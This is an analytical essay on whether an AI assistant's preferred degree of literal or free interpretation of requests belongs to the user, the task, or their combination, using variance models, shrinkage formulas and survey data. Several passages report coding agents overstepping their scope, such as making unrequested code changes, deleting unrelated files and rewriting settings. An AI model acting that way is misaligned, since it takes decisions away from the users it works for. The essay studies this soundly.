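# Does a preference for literal or free interpretation belong to the user, or to the user and the task together?

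## What interpretive latitude is, and what it would mean for it to belong to a user

People seldom write down everything they want when they ask an AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude for something. The assistant can keep to the words or guess at the purpose behind them. Interpretive latitude is how far an assistant may go beyond the literal wording of a request to serve what it thinks the person wants. Some people like a lot of it and others very little. Many assistants now keep a memory of their users, so a designer could store this preference once and apply it to everything the person asks. That works only if the preference belongs to the person, rather than to the person and the task together.

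Suppose Ruth, an engineer at a small software company, makes two requests on the same day. In the morning she pastes in a function that produces customer invoices and writes "tidy up this function". On a literal reading, the assistant renames a few confusing variables, straightens the layout and deletes a line that does nothing, without changing the function's behaviour. On a free reading, it assumes she wants better invoice code, so it splits the function in two, changes how it treats an empty invoice and updates the code that calls it. In the afternoon she writes "give me ideas for the launch". The literal reading is that she wants ideas for the launch event on the date she has already fixed. On a free reading, she wants to get the product noticed, so the assistant may suggest dropping the event or starting quietly with twenty friendly customers.

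Ruth may well want a literal reading when she asks for a change to invoice code and a free one when she asks for launch ideas. She has to check every changed line of the code, because a mistake would put a wrong bill in front of a customer. A silly launch idea takes her two seconds to dismiss, while a list that stays inside her own assumptions is of little use to her. Her colleague Karim could want the reverse. He has good automated tests and no patience for old code, so he is happy to have it rewritten. The board has already approved his launch plan, so he wants ideas that fit it.

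The morning half of the example is a common problem with coding agents, which are assistants that edit files and run commands for a developer. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of such agents, reports that even when they had a single function to complete, they made unintended changes to its body in up to 59% of cases and altered surrounding code they should have preserved in up to 21.5%. Those are the highest rates in the test, so a typical agent did better. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, describes the same behavior, with agents treating a narrow task as permission to add infrastructure or change the architecture.

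### Latitude, initiative and autonomy

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, states that Claude should read a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for a word that means happy may want several, so giving only one is too literal. A user who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want new content, so substantive edits are too liberal. Both requests are about writing, which suggests that a category that broad does not determine the right amount of latitude.

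*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the literal end more sharply. It distinguishes the requirements a user states, the requirements the task actually has, and the agent's working estimate of what the task requires. An agent executes an instruction literally when its estimate includes only the stated requirements. In the paper's running example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that builds exactly what the owner asked for charges customers twice.

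Cases like that are common. Liu and colleagues examined 100 real coding sessions and found that 56% of the first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added afterwards from the project itself. In their own benchmark, agents that treated the instruction as evidence about the goal scored 16 to 34 points higher than agents told to infer nothing. So some latitude is simply competence, since nobody, including Ruth and Karim, would want the double charge.

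A user's preference matters when the evidence can't settle how to interpret a request. For example, no one can tell from logs or records whether "tidy up" includes splitting a function in two, because the project works either way. The answer depends on what the person would like, and this is the part of latitude that a designer might hope to store. The benchmark of Liu and colleagues excludes this part by design, since the project determines every requirement before the agent starts.

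Initiative is doing or proposing things the person did not ask for. The boundary with latitude is gradual, and the useful test is whether the assistant would defend the extra work as part of what the request meant. If Ruth's assistant splits the function because it takes "tidy" to cover that, it has used latitude. If it also repairs a bug it notices in the neighbouring function, it has shown initiative, since no reading of her request covers that. Proposing and doing are both initiative, but a person may welcome one and resent the other. Anthropic also treats them differently, saying that Claude should point out other bugs it notices while fixing the one the user named, but not necessarily fix them.

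*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* lists, among its recurring patterns, agents that took a request for explanation as permission to change code. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gives a rule for this: "A critique is not a work order." A developer who asks why a function is slow wants a diagnosis, and an agent that optimises the function instead takes away her decision about whether the repair is worth making.

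Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, treat such extra actions as a problem of authorization, separate from a failure of ability. While doing harmless-looking jobs, their agents sometimes deleted unrelated files or rewrote settings the user had never mentioned. On Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the rate of overeager actions rose from 0% to 17.1% when the researchers removed the statement of permitted scope from the prompt and changed nothing else. An assistant has little to interpret when the request states its scope, so latitude matters for requests that leave the scope unstated.

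*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* also gives a rough idea of how often agents overreach without misreading the request. About 39% of the episodes it classes as overreach also involved a misread intention. In the rest, the agent did more than the developer asked but no misreading was recorded, so a better reading of the request would presumably not have stopped it.

Autonomy is how much an assistant does without stopping for approval. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's counterpart to Anthropic's document, treats it separately from interpretation. Under one principle, the assistant should consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. Another covers the agreed scope of autonomy: which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has switched on automatic application of code changes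 and asks for a fix to a memory leak (memory that a program fails to release). The assistant interprets the request narrowly but acts with a lot of autonomy, repairing the leak directly in the user's editor and doing nothing else.

The opposite combination is just as easy to imagine. An assistant could take Ruth's "tidy up this function" as an invitation to redesign the invoice code, but write the redesign as a draft and change nothing until she agrees. She might like that, and she might also be content for an assistant to rename variables across two hundred files without asking, so long as it changes nothing else. Knowing how often Ruth wants to approve things would therefore not tell us how freely she wants her words read.

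### Most studies measure a stand-in

Researchers have measured autonomy and delegation far more often than latitude. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked how much autonomy they gave the agent in each of 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). They had first tried a question with five roles, from operator to observer, and replaced it because people in the pilot found the roles hard to interpret. The scale is easier to answer, but it combines several preferences in one number. Ruth may choose 2 for invoice code because agents misread her requests. Karim may choose 2 because he fears a command that wipes the database, though he would happily let the agent interpret his requests freely if he could see a draft.

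Other answers in the same survey show both motives. When asked why they step in while an agent is running, 51% of the developers said that it had changed more than they requested, and 34% said that it was about to run a risky or destructive command. The first reason concerns latitude or initiative, while the second concerns only autonomy. The survey also found that 57% wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous. That preference is about how the agent interprets instructions, but they could express it only as a preference about when the agent stops.

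Usage records have the same limitation to a greater degree. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on a study by Anthropic, says that new users of Claude Code let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users grant more autonomy. The records show who turned on automatic approval, but not whether a person who approves everything in advance also writes long, exact instructions and expects the agent to follow them to the letter.

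Benchmarks of overreach come closer to measuring latitude, but they don't include individual users who could be pleased or annoyed. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* and Qu and colleagues count actions that fall outside a boundary the researchers set. Latitude can therefore only be inferred from any of these designs. The inference is stronger when people say they supervise closely because the assistant misunderstands them, and weak when only a level of approval is known.

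### Where the preference might belong

Ruth's two wishes do not by themselves show whose preference this is. Perhaps everybody wants literal execution for invoice code and free interpretation for launch ideas, in which case we learn something about the tasks and very little about her. In a six-person study by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Mixed-Initiative Context*, one participant behaved much as Ruth does. She welcomed the assistant's active suggestions while brainstorming but did not want them to interrupt her once she had set a direction. The suggestions concerned how to organise the conversation, so this is again an example of initiative. The participant's switch rules out only a preference that stays at the same level whatever she is doing.

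Telling those apart takes at least two people and two tasks. The invented ratings below, from 1 (completely literal) to 5 (very free), show how much latitude Ruth and Karim would want under each of four answers.

| The preference belongs to | Ruth, invoice code | Ruth, launch ideas | Karim, invoice code | Karim, launch ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the user | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| the task | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
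| both, added together | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| the particular pair | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

If the preference belongs to the user, Ruth wants her requests read literally whatever the task, and Karim is always relaxed about how his are read. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how well language models infer preferences from past conversations, disputes this kind of assumption, which it says is common in work on personalization.

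If interpretive latitude belongs to the task, two users with the same task would want the same latitude, and the assistant needs to recognise the kind of task but not who set it. OpenAI leans this way when the assistant has no better information, saying it should generally assume that users have goals and preferences like those of an average, reasonable person. The assistant should also take account of context and user history where it has them, so the average is only a starting point.

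When the effects of user and task add together, Ruth and Karim both want more freedom for launch ideas than for invoice code, and Karim wants more than Ruth by the same margin on each. The preference then belongs to the user in a weaker sense, because Ruth keeps the same position relative to other people even though her level changes from task to task. A designer who learned that she is stricter than most on invoice code could safely guess that she is stricter than most on launch ideas, and would only need to adjust for what is usual for the task.

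If the preference belongs to the user and the task together, that guess fails. Ruth is stricter than Karim on one task and freer on the other, and averaging over tasks makes them look identical. Predicting what either of them wants requires knowing that person's preference on that kind of task. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers' general levels and the activities' averages together left most of the variation in autonomy ratings unexplained, though some of that remainder is measurement error.

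How much of a preference belongs to the user and the task together depends partly on how finely one divides the tasks. Kim and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants an assistant to favour classical methods in a paper with one collaborator, after earlier disagreements, and to embrace computational methods in a paper with another who argued for them. Her preferences look stable if each collaboration counts as its own kind of task, but she seems to keep changing her mind if both count as "editing a paper". The researcher and the users in the benchmark are invented, so the example shows that such preferences are coherent but not how many people have them.

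A fifth possibility is that the preference changes with the occasion. Ruth may want the same function fixed exactly as she described it when a customer is waiting, and a week later she may be curious what the assistant would do with it. A participant in the study by Li and colleagues said he ignored the assistant's suggestions when he was confident of his direction and welcomed them when he had no idea about the problem. The assistant could not have known which was the case from his name or the label on the task. Distinguishing this possibility from the pair answer requires asking the same person about the same task repeatedly, and the next part of the argument depends on a formula that does this.

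The answer determines what a designer should store: one value for each person, one value for each kind of task that everyone shares, both, or a separate value for each person on each kind of task. It also determines when to ask about the preference. A question at sign-up can capture only what stays the same for a person, so a preference that depends on whether a customer is waiting calls for a question at the time of the request. Finally, it determines whether the assistant can apply a preference from one task to another. If Ruth is strict only about invoice code, an assistant that is just as strict when she asks for launch ideas that afternoon will give her a safe list of ideas she had already thought of.

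## When one setting per user is enough

A short formula covers all the possible answers at once. When one person makes one kind of request on one occasion,

preferred latitude = overall mean + user effect + task effect + pair effect + occasion effect.

The overall mean is the average over all people and all tasks, on the scale from 1 (literal) to 5 (free). The user effect is how far one person's average is from the overall mean, and the task effect is how far the average for one kind of task is from it. The pair effect is what is particular to one person on one task beyond the user and task effects. The occasion effect includes whatever changes for the same person on the same task from one time to the next, such as hurry or mood, as well as measurement error, such as ticking 3 today after ticking 4 last week for the same wish.

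A per-user setting keeps only the overall mean and the user effect, while a shared task default keeps only the overall mean and the task effect. A designer can combine the two by storing a default for each task and, for each person, how much stricter or looser than average she is. A pair setting, which stores one value for each person on each kind of task, keeps everything except the occasion effect.

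### Two people, two tasks

Suppose two invented users, Ana and Ben, want these amounts of latitude.

| | Production code | Brainstorming | Own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Ben | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Task average | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 |

With one number per user, Ana gets 2.5 for everything, which is 1.5 points too free for her code and 1.5 points too literal for her brainstorming. Ben's 3.5 also misses by 1.5 on each task. Fixing these errors doesn't require a separate value for each person on each task, because adjusting the overall mean of 3 once for the user and once for the task reproduces all four values exactly. Ana is half a point more literal than average and Ben half a point freer, while code sits 1.5 below the mean and brainstorming 1.5 above it. Ana's code, for example, gets 3 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 1. Even shared task defaults, with no adjustment for the user, miss by only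 half a point.

Now change the preferences.

| | Production code | Brainstorming | Own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Task average | 2 | 4 | 3 |

A per-user setting gives both Ana and Ben a 3, which matches Ben's preferences exactly but misses Ana's by two points on each task. Adding shared task defaults gives both of them a 2 for code and a 4 for brainstorming, which is off by one point in all four cases. Only a separate setting for each user and task matches both people's preferences.

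Ana's preference changes between tasks by three points in one table and four in the other, so variation across tasks is not enough to show that anyone needs pair settings. Whether they do depends on whether people's preferences change in the same way from task to task. If every participant in an interview study says "it depends what I'm doing", that is a reason to have task defaults, but a designer would still need to know whether the participants disagree about which tasks should get a free reading.

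### How large an error each scheme leaves

A scheme's error is the sum of the terms it drops. The expected squared error is the square of that sum, averaged over many people, tasks and occasions. Each effect averages to zero and, in the model, the effects are uncorrelated with one another, so the cross-products average to zero and the expected squared error is the sum of the variances of the dropped effects. U, T, P and O are the variances of the user, task, pair and occasion effects.

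| What the designer stores | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| one value for everybody | U + T + P + O |
| a per-user setting | T + P + O |
| a shared task default | U + P + O |
| user effect plus shared task default | P + O |
| a pair setting | O |

The two small tables follow this pattern. In the table where Ana and Ben move together, T is 2.25 and P is zero, so a per-user setting has an expected squared error of 2.25, the square of 1.5. In the other table, T and P are both 1, so the expected squared error is 2 for a per-user setting and 1 for the combination.

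One number per user is enough on its own only when T and P are both small, meaning that people hardly change from task to task. It beats a shared task default only when U is larger than T. With shared task defaults added, one number per user is enough whenever P is small, which is a much weaker condition. The defaults are also easy to learn because they draw on everybody's data. No stored value can anticipate O, so it stays in every row. An assistant could reduce it only by asking, which takes effort from the user, or by picking up signs of hurry in the request.

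### How much data a pair setting needs

The table assumes that the designer already knows every effect. This is least realistic for pair effects, because everyone's brainstorming requests help estimate the task effect, but only Ana's help estimate her pair effect.

Suppose the assistant has seen n of these requests and, after each, learned how much latitude she wanted. The average of those n observations differs from her true level by an error with variance O/n. The alternative is pooling, which means ignoring her record on this task and predicting from the user and task effects alone. That misses by her pair effect, with variance P. So the pair's own average is the better guide when O/n is smaller than P, or

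n > O / P.

If occasions typically shift her preference by a full point (O = 1) and pair effects are typically half a point (P = 0.25), her own average predicts better after more than four observations. If pair effects are typically a quarter of a point, it takes more than sixteen, which would be well over a year for a person who brainstorms once a month.

The designer doesn't have to pick one or the other, though. A blend does better than both:

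stored value = pooled prediction + w × (own average − pooled prediction).

The error of the blend has two parts, w times the noise in the average and (1 − w) times the pair effect that the blend fails to capture. Its variance is w² × O/n + (1 − w)² × P, which is smallest when

w = n / (n + O/P).

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls the person's own average towards the pooled prediction, and more strongly when there is little data. Suppose O/P = 4, the pooled prediction for Ana's brainstorming is 4, and her two observations average 5. Her own average gets a weight of 2/6, so the assistant should store 4.33. After twelve observations averaging 5, the weight is 12/16 and the stored value is 4.75. At two observations, the expected squared error is 0.25 for the pooled prediction, 0.5 for her own average and 0.17 for the blend, excluding the occasion variance that no scheme can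 remove.

The statistical argument against pair settings is weaker than it first looks, because an assistant can keep one from the first observation and gradually give it more weight. The practical difficulty is deciding what counts as an observation. If Ana asks for five rounds of ideas during one rushed afternoon, all five reflect the same hurry and together provide little more evidence than one. And if she complains when the assistant goes too far but not when it is too timid, her corrections will push the stored value below what she wants, however many she makes.

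### Why a study has to ask the same question twice

Both the data rule and the shrinkage weight require separate values for P and O, which a study can't estimate if it asks each person about each task only once. If Ana gives brainstorming a 5 where the pooled prediction is 4, the extra point may be a lasting peculiarity of hers or just a good mood, and we can't tell which from a single answer. The survey by Wu and colleagues asked developers for one rating per activity, so it can estimate P + O but not P or O separately.

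Asking people the same question again after an interval makes it possible to separate P, the variance of the pair effect, from O, the variance due to the occasion. The pair effect is the same both times, so a person's two answers differ only because of the occasions, and the variance of that difference is 2O. Halving it gives O, and subtracting O from the unexplained remainder gives P.

The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp applied this reasoning to the question of whether beauty is in the eye of the beholder. *Once More* (Hönekopp, 2006) points out that researchers had concluded that people largely agree about which faces are attractive because a face's average rating is so reliable from one group of judges to another. But averages become reliable when enough judges are included. Eighty judges whose ratings correlate at only .10 with one another produce face averages with a reliability of about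 .90. Similarly, a survey of a few hundred developers about production code may estimate their mean preference precisely without showing whether it suits any of them.

In Hönekopp's first experiment, about thirty judges rated photographs of 77 faces from 1 to 7 and did so again a week later in a new random order. Judges correspond to users here and faces to tasks. Faces accounted for 34.0% of the variance, judges for 12.6%, and the particular combination of judge and face for 32.7%. Another 18.2% was error, and 2.4% came from judges being more generous in one session than in the other. One number per judge would therefore leave about 87% of the variance unexplained, one shared number per face 66%, and the two together 53%. Because the judges rated every face twice, Hönekopp could distinguish taste from noise in that 53% and show that a separate number for each judge on each face would leave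 only about 21%.

One earlier rating by the same judge is enough to satisfy the data rule in this case. Hönekopp estimated the error variance at 0.387 and the judge-by-face variance at 0.694, a ratio of 0.56, so that one rating predicts better than pooling.

That ratio comes from judgments of faces, and it would be rash to assume that it also holds for preferences about literal or free interpretation. Even for faces, the balance between shared and personal judgment depends on the question. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* reports that people rating how masculine or feminine unfamiliar faces looked agreed with their own earlier ratings at .87 and with one another at .79, which left little room for personal differences. For dominance the figures were .62 and .37, which left a lot of room for them. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* describes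 preferences for voices as mostly personal.

The task share also depends on which tasks a study includes. When Hönekopp reanalysed only the faces of middling attractiveness, private taste made up 84% of the stable variance (leaving out differences between judges' averages). With only the most and least attractive faces, it made up 35%. The judges were the same and the judge-by-face variance was nearly the same in both halves (0.64 and 0.68), but the variance between faces rose from 0.13 to 1.26. A study of latitude that compares production code with brainstorming has likewise chosen two extremes and will probably find a large task share. A study of eleven kinds of coding work will find a smaller one, and personal differences will look more important even if they are the same size in scale points. P and O themselves are therefore easier to compare across studies than percentages are.

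Differences between users' average ratings may partly reflect how they use the scale rather than what they prefer. One of Hönekopp's imaginary judges, Jessica, gives every face two points less than average. She may find them all less attractive, or she may just use the scale differently. To check whether such differences are real, he timed 100 students and found that those who gave higher ratings on average also looked at the faces somewhat longer, with correlations between .23 and .31. He took this to mean that the differences between judges are at least partly real. The same doubt applies to a person who ticks 2 for every task in a latitude survey. If the 2s are partly a habit of avoiding the upper end of scales, an assistant that stores them will be more literal than she wants.

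### When reading too freely costs more

A reading that is a point too free and one that is a point too literal are often not equally bad, but squared error treats them as if they were. If an assistant takes too much freedom with Ruth's invoice code, she has to find and reverse changes she didn't ask for, whereas if it takes too little, she has to send another message.

Suppose each point of excess freedom carries a penalty of four and each point of excess literalness a penalty of one. Raising a person's setting by one small step adds four units of penalty per point on requests where she wants less freedom than the setting gives, and removes one unit per point on requests where she wants more. This lowers the total penalty until four times the share of requests below the setting equals the share above it, which happens when one fifth of her preferences lie below. The best single setting is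 therefore the 20th percentile of her preferences, well below her average. For other penalties, the percentile is the penalty for excess literalness divided by the sum of the two penalties.

Ana, from the second table, wants 1 for production code and 5 for brainstorming. If she does equal amounts of each, her 20th percentile is 1. At that setting, the penalty is 0 for each code request and 4 for each brainstorming request, an average of 2. At her mean preference, 3, the penalties would be 8 and 2, an average of 5. So the assistant reads all her requests literally, which protects her production code but makes it less useful for brainstorming.

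A single setting can also serve production code badly. If production code makes up only one request in ten, the 20th percentile is 5. Reading every request freely then gives an average penalty of 1.6, against 3.6 for reading every request literally, but the penalty on each code request is 16. Free reading is the correct choice under these assumptions, though few people would accept it for code that bills customers. The result depends on the penalty growing in proportion to the size of the miss. If a four-point miss on live code is far more than four times as bad as a one-point miss, the best single setting goes back down, and brainstorming requests are again the ones read too literally.

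Asymmetric losses also change how the storage schemes compare. If a person's preferences roughly follow a bell curve around the designer's prediction, the best setting is 0.84 standard deviations below that prediction, and the expected loss is 1.4 times the standard deviation. Take T = 2.25, P = 0.25 and O = 1. A per-user setting should then be about 1.6 points below the person's average, with an expected loss of 2.6 per request. Adding shared task defaults reduces the margin to 0.9 and the loss to 1.6. Pair settings reduce the loss only slightly more, to 1.4. A coarser setting needs a larger margin because it has to protect the user across a wider range of situations.

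The four-to-one ratio is an assumption, and it can reverse. In Liu and colleagues' payment example, following the literal reading charges customers twice. If an overly literal reading does four times as much harm as an overly free one, the best setting is the 80th percentile.

### One rule in place of many numbers

It may be a mistake to ask whether the preference belongs to the user or to the user and the task together, because a person may have a single stable rule, such as "take me literally when the result is hard to undo". That rule would belong to her as firmly as any number could, and it would still produce a 1 (literal) for production code and a 5 (free) for brainstorming.

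The variance model contains only ratings, so it can't detect such a rule directly. If everyone follows the rule and changes to everyone's production code are hard to undo, the rule appears as a task effect. But suppose Ruth and Karim both follow it, and Karim has automated tests that catch a bad rewrite within minutes. Changes to the same function are then hard to undo for Ruth and easy for Karim. They will rate the same task differently, and the analysis will record a pair effect even though they follow the same rule. A large P could therefore mean that people have a separate quirk for every task, so the assistant needs a value for each. Or it could mean that the task label leaves out something the assistant could look up, such as whether the project has tests.

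Personality psychologists argued over a similar problem for decades. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel pointed out that a person's behavior in one situation poorly predicts the same kind of behavior in another, with correlations of about .1 to .3. In the model, this correlation is U / (U + P + O), so a value of .2 means that the user effect accounts for a fifth of the differences between people in any one situation. Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that psychologists should look at averages instead of single behaviors. People's averages over several days often correlate at around .9 with their averages over other days.

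Both were right, and a standard formula for the reliability of averages connects them. If single situations correlate at .2, averages over thirty situations correlate at .88, because averaging shrinks the pair and occasion effects and leaves the user effect unchanged. For the same reason, the average ratings of faces by eighty judges can be reliable even when the judges barely agree. Diener and Larsen's *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency* found the same contrast in 42 people who reported their feelings on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions. Single responses were rarely consistent, but people's mean levels were very stable.

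Epstein's point shows designers that the user effect is real and measurable, but it does not make a per-user setting accurate, because the assistant has to apply the setting to a single request, not to an average of thirty. Mischel and Shoda (1995) compare this to climate in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*. Knowing that San Francisco is reliably cooler than Los Angeles is useful, but it is a poor basis for forecasting the weather on a particular day.

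Diener and Larsen also found that people who were consistent across one pair of situations tended to be consistent across others. If that holds for latitude, some users resemble Ben in the second table, for whom one number works perfectly, and others resemble Ana. The model above doesn't account for this difference because it uses a single P for everybody.

Shoda, Mischel and Wright's 1994 summer-camp study tested whether the variation that Epstein averaged away was only noise. The researchers observed children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each over six weeks. They recorded behavior such as verbal aggression in five situations: a peer teased or provoked the child, a peer made a friendly approach, or an adult praised the child, warned them, or excluded them from the group for a while. They then expressed each child's behavior relative to what was normal in that situation, which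 removes the task effect, and split the observations into two samples. If only noise remained, a child's profile across the five situations in one sample would be unrelated to their profile in the other.

The profiles did repeat. The average correlation between the samples was .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for prosocial talk. One child was much more aggressive than others when an adult gave a warning and less aggressive than average when a peer was friendly, and another showed roughly the opposite pattern. Macmillan's *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children*, a textbook figure based on the study, notes that the two had similar levels of aggression overall, like the matching averages in the second table.

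Under the model, the correlation between the two samples is roughly P / (P + O/n), which is also the shrinkage weight. So even with a whole summer of observations, the best estimate of a child's pattern would move only about halfway from the usual pattern to the one in the sample for verbal aggression, and about a fifth of the way for prosocial talk. The personal patterns were real, but learning them would take many observations. The children at this camp also had emotional disturbances, and the study measured what they did, which is some distance from what an adult would like an assistant to do.

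Mischel and Shoda built their theory on these results. They describe a person by if-then profiles, stable personal rules that give different behavior in different situations. In their illustration, one person gets irritated when people ignore her, and another when people tell him personal stories. If both spend time in a place where nobody talks and then in one where everybody does, they are equally irritable overall, but in opposite places. Mischel and Shoda also simulated 100 people who differed only in how features of a situation triggered their reactions, with no general trait built in. Most of the simulated people had stable profiles, and some also showed more of the behavior on average than others. The exact figures depend on how much randomness the simulation includes, so it shows only what is possible. But because a set of rules can produce a user effect, finding one is not evidence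 against rules.

They also went back to data on the conscientiousness of 63 college students. The students who saw themselves as consistent were no more consistent across situations than the others, but their if-then profiles were more stable, with a correlation near .5, compared with almost zero for those who saw themselves as variable. So a user who answers a sign-up question with "I always want you to do exactly what I say" may be sincerely reporting a rule with conditions that she has not spelled out.

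Hoff and Bashir's 2015 review of 101 papers on trust in automation similarly distinguishes dispositional, situational and learned trust. Zhang et al. summarize dispositional trust as a person's enduring tendency to trust automation, influenced by culture, age and gender. It resembles the user effect, while situational trust depends on the circumstances of use and covers parts of the task, pair and occasion effects. It is less clear how dispositional and situational trust combine. Pak et al. (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, argue that models like this one address the role of the domain, such as transport or medicine, only indirectly, and leave its interaction with personal factors as an open empirical question.

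The variance model treats a person's preference as fixed apart from passing fluctuations, so it leaves out learned trust, which grows or shrinks with experience of a particular system. If an assistant once broke Ben's invoices, he may want literal readings for months afterwards, and an average over his whole history will overstate how much freedom he now wants it to take. More observations help only while the preference stays the same, so a stored value needs to give recent evidence more weight.

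### What a stored rule needs

An assistant can apply a single numerical setting to any request without understanding the situation. To apply a rule like "literally when the result is hard to undo", it has to judge at the time of the request whether that is so. For code it can often check, by looking for tests or finding out whether a change goes straight to customers. Other conditions are harder to detect. One participant in the study by Li and colleagues wanted suggestions only when he was unsure of his direction. That is a good rule, but an assistant would usually have to ask him whether he was unsure.

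Ana wants a setting of 1 when the result is hard to undo and 5 when it isn't, and her requests are split evenly between the two. Using the earlier penalties, treating a risky request as safe adds 16 and treating a safe one as risky adds 4, so the average mistake adds 10. The best single setting had an average penalty of 2 per request. The rule therefore beats the single setting if the assistant misjudges fewer than one request in five, and it can do better still if the assistant chooses the literal reading when unsure.

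The condition also has to matter to the person. The camp researchers avoided labels such as "woodworking" or "dining hall", because knowing how a child behaves at woodworking helps little in predicting how they behave elsewhere. Instead, they asked children and staff to describe everything they knew about a particular child and collected the qualifying phrases, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". From these they identified two features: whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant, and whether it involved an adult or another child. "Production code" and "brainstorming" are labels like "woodworking". A designer could copy the method by asking developers how a close colleague likes instructions to be interpreted and collecting every phrase that begins with "when" or "unless".

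Mendoza-Denton and Mischel's *Incorporating If . . . Then . . . Signatures in Person Perception* found that observers used a person's stable if-then pattern to infer the person's motives. An assistant that guesses the motive behind Ana's corrections is doing something similar, but it may settle on a plausible motive she doesn't have. If it showed her the rule in words and let her edit it, she could catch some of these errors, which would be much harder to do from the number 2.5 alone.

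Learning a rule like Ana's requires evidence from both sides of its condition. Fifty requests about live code will give the assistant a lot of evidence about one half of the rule and none about the other. A rule also needs a way to settle conflicts, which don't arise with a single number. If Ana asks the assistant to brainstorm fixes for an outage and apply the best one, the brainstorming calls for a free reading, but applying the fix is hard to undo. A sensible assistant would interpret the brainstorming freely and the fix literally, but "literal when it is hard to undo" doesn't specify that the request should be split in two.

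A rule covers tasks the user has never tried. When Ana first asks for a database migration, the assistant has no setting for her on that task. Without a rule, it can use only her general preference and the shared default for migrations, if there is one. If she has a rule for irreversible or hard-to-reverse actions, it applies immediately, as long as the assistant recognises that a migration is hard to reverse.

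## Surveys that ask the same people about many tasks

To separate the effect of the user from the effect of the task, researchers need many people to rate the same tasks. Two surveys from 2026, one of software developers and one of drivers, did so, and the researchers reported what share of the variance in the answers came from each source. A third survey from that year covers nine areas of everyday life, but the researchers reported averages rather than shares. All three surveys measure preferences about autonomy or delegation, so they are relevant here only if preferences about how freely to interpret a request vary in similar ways.

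### Developers and their coding agents

The 203 developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues rated 11 activities based on the past month or their last typical month at work. They most often gave high autonomy (4 or 5 out of 5) for testing (53% of developers) and documentation (51%), and least often for security and compliance (39%) and planning (34%).

Developers differed from one another on each activity far more than the activities differed on average. Even for testing, 12% supervised the agent closely, and even for planning, 13% let it work independently. To compare these differences, Wu and colleagues fitted a model that gives each developer and each activity its own average level. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variance (95% confidence interval 22.7 to 32.7%), and differences between activities accounted for 2.1% (0.4 to 4.8%). Neither accounted for the remaining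 70.3%.

The steps on a scale from 1 to 5 may not be equally large, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a model that doesn't assume they are. In that model, developers accounted for 29% of the variation and activities for 2%. The result also held separately for the 124 people recruited through social media and referrals and for the 79 from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Wu and colleagues conclude that autonomy varies more between developers than between activities. Their comparison is right, but the share that neither explains is two and a half times as large as the developers' share.

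### Drivers and their cars

Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, asked 126 people, nearly all living in Germany, about 14 things a car's assistant could do, such as adjusting the seat, sending a text message or overtaking the vehicle ahead. Participants chose among five levels of autonomy. At level 0 the driver does the task alone, at 1 the system makes suggestions, at 2 it acts once the driver approves, at 3 it acts unless the driver objects, and at 4 it simply acts. People could pick several levels for one function, and the researchers averaged them.

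Most functions averaged between 1 and 2, but weather updates (2.77) and ambient lighting (2.48) were well above that range, and starting a movie (0.53) was well below it. Differences between functions accounted for 20% of the variance, and differences between participants for another 20%. The other 60% consisted of individual participants' preferences for particular functions, and noise.

Zepf and colleagues also tested whether a designer could predict the right level for a new function from its characteristics. Each participant rated all 14 functions on twelve characteristics, including safety risk, social risk, privacy, urgency and complexity. The researchers then trained models on 13 functions to predict the average level for the one left out, and repeated this for each function. The predictions put the functions in roughly the right order, and their rank correlations with the real averages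 were 0.61 to 0.73. A designer could use such predictions to choose a sensible shared default for a new function.

The models were much worse at predicting what an individual wanted. They scored a level the person had chosen above one the person had not chosen only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the models had seen every function in training, the twelve ratings gave them no advantage over knowing which function it was.

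This result bears on the idea that a large pair effect could hide a single rule that everybody shares. If all drivers followed the rule "less autonomy when it is risky" and differed only in how risky they found each function, the models should have predicted individual choices well, because they had each driver's own risk ratings. Perhaps they didn't because drivers follow different rules, which a model trained on everyone would not separate, or because the ratings are noisy. The list of characteristics may also be missing one that matters, such as whether an action can be undone. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant more autonomy, 19% of the answers mentioned being able to undo an action.

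### What each stored setting would capture

In the variance model, U accounts for 27.6% of the variance for the developers and 20% for the drivers, T accounts for 2.1% and 20%, and P + O accounts for the remaining 70.3% and 60%. These shares imply how much of the variance in ratings each kind of stored setting could capture. Neither paper includes this calculation, and the last two rows depend on an assumption about P + O.

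| What the designer stores | Developers | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| a shared task default | 2% | 20% |
| a per-user setting | 28% | 20% |
| user effect plus shared task default | 30% | 40% |
| a pair setting, if half the remainder is pair effect | 65% | 70% |
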